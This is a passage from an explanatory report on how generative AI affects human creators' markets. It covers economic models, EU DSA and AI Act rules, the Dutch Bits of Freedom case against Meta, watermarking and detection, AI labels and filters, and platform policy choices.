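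### What formal models of the competition predict

Some researchers have tried to work out mathematically how human creators and AI might share a market. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, treat it as a contest for a limited audience. If human creators produce s units of work in total, a creator who makes x units gets this share of the audience:

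x / (s + αs^b)

The term αs^b is the AI's output, which grows with s, the amount of human work it can learn from. Suppose ten people make 10 units each, so s is 100, and α is 1. If b is 0.5, the AI makes 10 units and each person's share of the audience falls from 10% to 9.1%. If b is 0.9, the AI makes about 63 units and the share falls to 6.1%. Creators then earn less from each unit and make fewer units.

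When creators in the model can also use AI, those with the highest costs switch to it first. In simulations, total human output shrinks as AI improves, but the few efficient people who still work by hand can earn more on average than before. They also put relatively more effort into niche topics. A sharp fall in human work limits the AI too, because it has less to learn from. In practice, this limit is probably weaker, since a generator keeps what it learned from old pictures.

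The stock library fits these predictions quite well, because weaker artists left and others moved into niches. Pixiv doesn't fit them. The people who posted most there should have needed the least effort per image, yet they cut their uploads the most, and hardly any established artists switched to AI. Yao and colleagues say their model suits people who post often and with little effort on sites such as TikTok, and may apply less well to the arts.

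Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, assume that AI is cheap but cannot produce work above a certain quality. In their model, the least skilled creators leave the market, those of middling skill use AI, and only the most skilled keep working by hand. Nobody makes work just slightly better than the AI's, because the small gain in quality does not cover the cost of making it by hand. Zhang and Zhang call this gap a "middle-class hollow".

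In their model, every buyer also loses time to the clutter that AI creates. Suppose a buyer values a human-made picture at $10, pays $6 and spends $1 worth of time searching, for a gain of $3. If competition from AI cuts the price to $5 but the search takes $3 worth of time, the gain falls to $2. If the search takes more than $5 worth of time, the buyer gives up. If buyers hardly notice the clutter, total welfare in the model keeps rising as AI spreads, although some creators still leave the market. If buyers mind it a lot, welfare falls once AI spreads past a certain point.

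The simulations cannot show whether human creators will survive, because Zhang and Zhang chose settings under which some would survive and others would not. CGTrader's figures partly support the idea of a hollow middle. The highest-rated models kept about two-thirds of the revenue from 3D graphics, as the theory would suggest, but prices fell most at the bottom, not in the middle.

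## Labels, user controls and European rules

In Zhang and Zhang's model, AI-generated work hurts buyers mainly by wasting their time, so people might benefit from knowing which work is AI-generated or being able to filter it out. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people some control over how platforms rank posts, and its AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content and sometimes to disclose it. Platforms have also added labels, filters and bans.

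### A feed without profiling

Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must name the most important criteria and explain why these matter more than others, but they need not publish the weights. A platform could comply by saying that it considers how likely a person is to reply. That would not tell anyone which post came first in the example of the handmade chair and the sneer, because the order depended on whether the reply weight was above 7.5.

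Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed meets this requirement, and so does a single list of the most popular posts shown to everyone. New musicians might do worse under such a list than under personalised ranking, since the personalised shelf in Spotify's experiment spread listening over more podcasts than the popularity chart did.

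Nobody seems to know how many Europeans use these options. Fabbri (2026) notes in *Ineffective by design* that the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, advertised a contract in August 2025 partly to find out how often people switch. The closest figure comes from the United States, where 24% of Gauthier and colleagues' volunteers had chosen X's chronological feed.

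### The Dutch case against Meta

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025 because Facebook and Instagram made the unprofiled feed hard to find and kept switching people back after they chose it. Someone could select it, visit another part of the app and return to find the profiled feed again.

On 2 October, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to remember a Dutch user's choice even after the user closed the app, and to make the option easy to reach on the home pages and in Reels, its short-video section. The court reasoned that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue". It gave Meta two weeks to comply and set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

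The case was urgent because the Netherlands had a national election on 29 October. Meta said the changes would take six to twelve months. The day before the vote, the appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling.

In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (10 March 2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta had by then dropped its objection to the finding that it had broken the DSA, though it plans to contest the finding in a full trial.

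The court rejected Bits of Freedom's argument that many people would not understand the small "v" beside "For You" on Instagram, because it considered this a common symbol for a menu. The group also complained that people who choose the feed without profiling lose useful functions, but the court did not rule on this because the group had not attached a claim to it. A platform may therefore still be able to make that feed less attractive.

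Meta appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in May, and the case is still pending. The court will check only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. In August, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that Meta now seemed to be following all the orders, although at least 4% of users had still seen the old interface two months after many others got the new one. The orders cover only the Netherlands. Fabbri warns that if Meta wins, Dutch users may go back to the version that the rest of the EU has.

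### The Commission's cases on addictive design

A right to change a setting doesn't help people who never open the menu. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA go further by requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates. The Commission has used these articles to challenge platforms' default settings.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Subject of the preliminary finding |
|---|---|---|
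| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design |
| 29 April | Meta | Age checks for children under 13 |
| July | TikTok | Protection of minors |
| July | Meta | Addictive design |
| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed |

The preliminary February finding covered endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's personalised recommender, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). The Commission said TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. Its suggestions, quoted in Computer Weekly's *European Commission: TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*, include disabling endless scrolling over time and adding effective breaks, including at night.

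Such tools can work if people set them up, as app limits did in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. But the researchers guided participants through the settings, and TikTok has no commercial reason to do that well.

The November finding is about repetition. The more someone interacts with one type of video, the more of it TikTok shows, and the European Commission warns in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that this can harm people when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Engagement data would not reveal the problem, because a teenager who finds comfort in videos about loneliness may watch them for as long as one who cannot stop.

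Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the November finding has implications for other large platforms with similar feeds. The Commission is still investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram, according to Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*.

All the findings in the table are preliminary. The Commission can still issue a final decision and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Unknown creators, who depend on TikTok's For You feed, would probably gain if TikTok broke up repetitive sequences with more varied videos, and lose if it relied more on accounts that people already follow.

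### What the AI Act covers

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that offer AI generators to make sure that the output carries a machine-readable mark and that software can detect it as artificial. People and organisations that use the generators professionally must tell their audience that AI was used in deep fakes and in text that informs the public on matters of public interest. A deep fake is AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles real or plausible people, objects, places or events and could pass as authentic.

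These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Union amended the Act to give generators already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. Content published before 2 August needs no mark or label, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Many of the AI tracks already on Deezer may therefore never carry one.

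The table applies the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not legally binding, to invented cases. In each case, someone in the EU publishes new work made with a generator that has to comply with the transparency obligations.

| Work | Must carry a hidden mark | Must carry a visible label |
|---|---|---|
| A party's realistic fake video of a rival politician | Yes | Yes |
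| A news site's AI-written election report that no person reviewed | Yes | Yes |
| The same report after an editor reviews it and takes responsibility | Yes | No |
| An AI-written romance novel | Yes | No |
| An AI clip of a dancing dumpling | Yes | No |
| A short story whose grammar AI corrected | No | No |

The dumpling needs no visible label because clearly fantastical content is not a deep fake, as the law firm William Fry explains in *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*. Deep fakes in clearly artistic or satirical works need only lighter disclosure.

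The Act mainly protects people from deception and does little for readers who just want to know whether a person wrote a novel. It also exempts people who use generators for purely personal purposes, including many hobbyists. According to heise online's *AI Transparency*, a May draft of the guidelines would still require labels on private posts that could influence political opinion.

Platforms that only host other people's content have no duties under Article 50, which is the largest gap for human creators. The Commission "strongly encouraged" them to preserve the marks, but Amazon could still receive novels marked as AI-generated and not tell readers. The Act also does not say how a recommender should rank AI-generated work or how a service should pay for it.

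A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to comply with the Act. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories by 18 November, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The list did not include the music generators Suno and Udio, or the video company Kuaishou. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act if they offer their generators in the EU, and must show in another way that they comply.

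### Four ways to identify AI-generated work

**Metadata** is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. A generator can add a digitally signed note that identifies what made the file, and software can use the signature to detect changes to the note. But a screenshot doesn't include the note, and many programs discard metadata when they save a copy. A file without a note was therefore not necessarily made by a person.

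**Watermarks** are patterns in the content itself that people don't notice. Google's version is SynthID, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, OpenAI and the voice company ElevenLabs among its partners. The code of practice combines watermarks with signed metadata, so one can survive when the other is lost.

In a simple text watermark, a secret rule divides the possible words into two halves, "green" and "red", each time the generator picks a word, and the generator slightly favours green. A person who doesn't know the rule will use about 50% green words, while the generator might use 65%.

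- In 200 words of machine-written text, about 130 are green. A person would reach 130 by chance less than once in 10,000 passages.
- If someone rewrites half the words, about 115 are green. A person would reach that about once in 50 passages.
- In a caption of 25 words, about 16 are green. A person would reach that about once in nine captions.

A watermark is strong evidence that AI generated a text if the text is long and unedited, but weak evidence if it is short or heavily edited. The watermark works only if the generator's developer adds it, and people who run open models on their own computers can often switch it off.

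**Detectors** look for traces that generators leave unintentionally, so they do not need anyone's cooperation. But their accuracy varies widely. Deezer's music detector, for example, makes far fewer mistakes than the text detectors researchers have used on the web.

**Self-declaration** takes little effort, and it can cover uses that software misses, such as an AI-written plot that a novelist turned into prose. But if labels reduce sales, the people with the most to hide have the strongest reason not to declare. So declarations work best where someone checks them, as the stock-photo library does.

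### What a label does to an audience

Experiments suggest that an AI label lowers people's opinion of a work even if the work is unchanged. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Participants seemed to assume that labelled headlines had no human supervision.

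*Bias Against AI Art Can Enhance Perceptions of Human Creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with 2,965 people, who valued art less when a label said AI had made it. This included people who said they could not tell the art from human work. Art labelled as human-made also seemed more creative next to art labelled as AI-made, so accurate labels could help human artists.

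These experiments mostly measured people's opinions, and people may care less about a label when they need a picture quickly. The labelled AI images in the stock-photo library, for example, still sold well.

Wrong labels harm the people who receive them. Suppose a site publishes 1,000 essays, of which 100 are machine-written, and labels them with a detector that has the error rates Visokay and colleagues measured. The detector would label about 73 of the machine-written essays and about 41 essays by people, so more than a third of the labels would be on human work. Readers might also trust the roughly 27 machine-written essays without a label more than they would if the site had no labels.

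Meta signed the code of practice but objected that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days*. Meta has an interest in fewer obligations, but the concern is reasonable. If nearly every photograph carries a label because a phone sharpened it, people will probably stop looking at the labels.

### Filters for AI content

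Some platforms let people act on the labels by adjusting how much AI-generated content they see. Pinterest added a setting in October 2025 for seeing fewer AI-generated pictures in categories such as beauty, art and home decor, and TikTok added a control in November for seeing more or less AI content. Neither company promises that its control will remove all AI content.

Art sites have had such tools for longer. *Platform AI Policies*, an appendix to a study by Huang, Fu and Ghose, describes several. Pixiv introduced an AI tag for uploads, a search filter and separate rankings for AI works in October 2022. DeviantArt automatically labels a picture if its metadata indicates AI use. Cubebrush, a marketplace for digital art, accepts labelled AI works but hides them from its search and shop pages.

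Pixiv provides the closest thing to a measured effect, and it is discouraging. Its filter arrived in the same month as NovelAI's image generator but did not prevent human-made illustrations from losing many of their bookmarks. The study had no version of Pixiv without the filter for comparison, so the loss might have been even larger without it.

A filter that people have to turn on helps the people who use it far more than it helps creators. If 20 of every 100 posts in a feed are AI-generated and the platform has labelled 12 of them, a filter that hides labelled posts leaves 8 AI-generated posts among the remaining 88. Creators gain visibility only in the feeds of people who turn the filter on.

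- For someone who turns on the filter, the AI share falls from 20% to about 9%, because 8 unlabelled posts remain among the other 88.
- If 5% of users turn it on, the human share of all showings rises from 80% to about 80.5%.

If the filter were on by default, the human share could rise to about 91%. Deezer excludes AI tracks from recommendations by default.

### How artists reacted to platforms' stances

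Creators also respond to what they think a platform's policy implies about them. Huang, Fu and Ghose studied two Chinese art sites that took opposite positions in early 2023. Graffiti Kingdom banned AI-generated images on 22 February, and on 6 March Lofter launched a tool that made profile pictures from written descriptions.

Because most people post less as time passes, the researchers compared artists who had been on a site for the same length of time. For example, they compared artists who had been on Lofter for eight months when the tool appeared with artists who had joined three to seven months earlier, looking at what the earlier group did around their own eighth month.

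NYU Stern reports that artists became less active on Lofter after the launch and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after the ban. They worried mainly that AI would replace them, that its pictures were poor and that it infringed copyright.

Lofter's tool is very unlikely to have caused this by flooding the site with pictures, because after complaints Lofter stopped people from downloading or publishing the images within a day, and it removed the tool on 8 March. Lofter apologised twice that month and said it had not used artists' work for training. Artists seem to have reacted more to the message, or to the public quarrel about it, than to competition from the images.

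The comparison sets what artists did in spring 2023 against what others did some months earlier, so a seasonal change or general anxiety about AI could affect the result. The results moved in opposite directions on the two sites, which makes a shared cause less likely, but some artists may have moved from Lofter to Graffiti Kingdom. In that case, a ban would attract artists from other sites without increasing the total amount of human art.

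### Exclude, label or let the audience decide

The best argument for excluding AI-generated work from recommendations is that it then takes no test showings away from human newcomers. Exclusion also makes fraud harder to disguise. Opponents object that people who enjoy AI-generated work lose access to it, and so do buyers who benefit from a larger selection. Exclusion also treats a musician who spent a month refining a generated song the same as someone who uploaded a thousand overnight.

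Labels leave the decision to the audience and do less harm when they are wrong. They can also raise the value of human work. But they do not free up test showings for that work, and they penalise people who admit to using AI but not those who hide it. To get honest declarations, a service has to make lying riskier than disclosing AI use.

Platforms that let audience response decide what to recommend need neither a definition of AI-generated work nor a detector. This seems to have been enough to limit the spread of AI clips on the Chinese video platform, and it lets good machine-made work succeed. The objection is that clicks and watch time are poor evidence of what people want, and that fake accounts can produce them too. Relying on audience response also doesn't protect artists whose customers really do prefer the cheaper substitute, though some economists would say these artists shouldn't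 be protected.

The choice should depend partly on how reliably a service can identify AI-generated work. At Deezer's error rates, exclusion would do very little harm to human musicians, and a service could let people appeal the few mistakes. The main text detector in Visokay and colleagues' study wrongly flagged 4.5% of human writing, so exclusion at that error rate would take recommendations away from about one human writer in 22. Book and article services therefore have a much weaker case for automatic exclusion, and a stronger one for limiting uploads, checking declarations and paying for reviewers.
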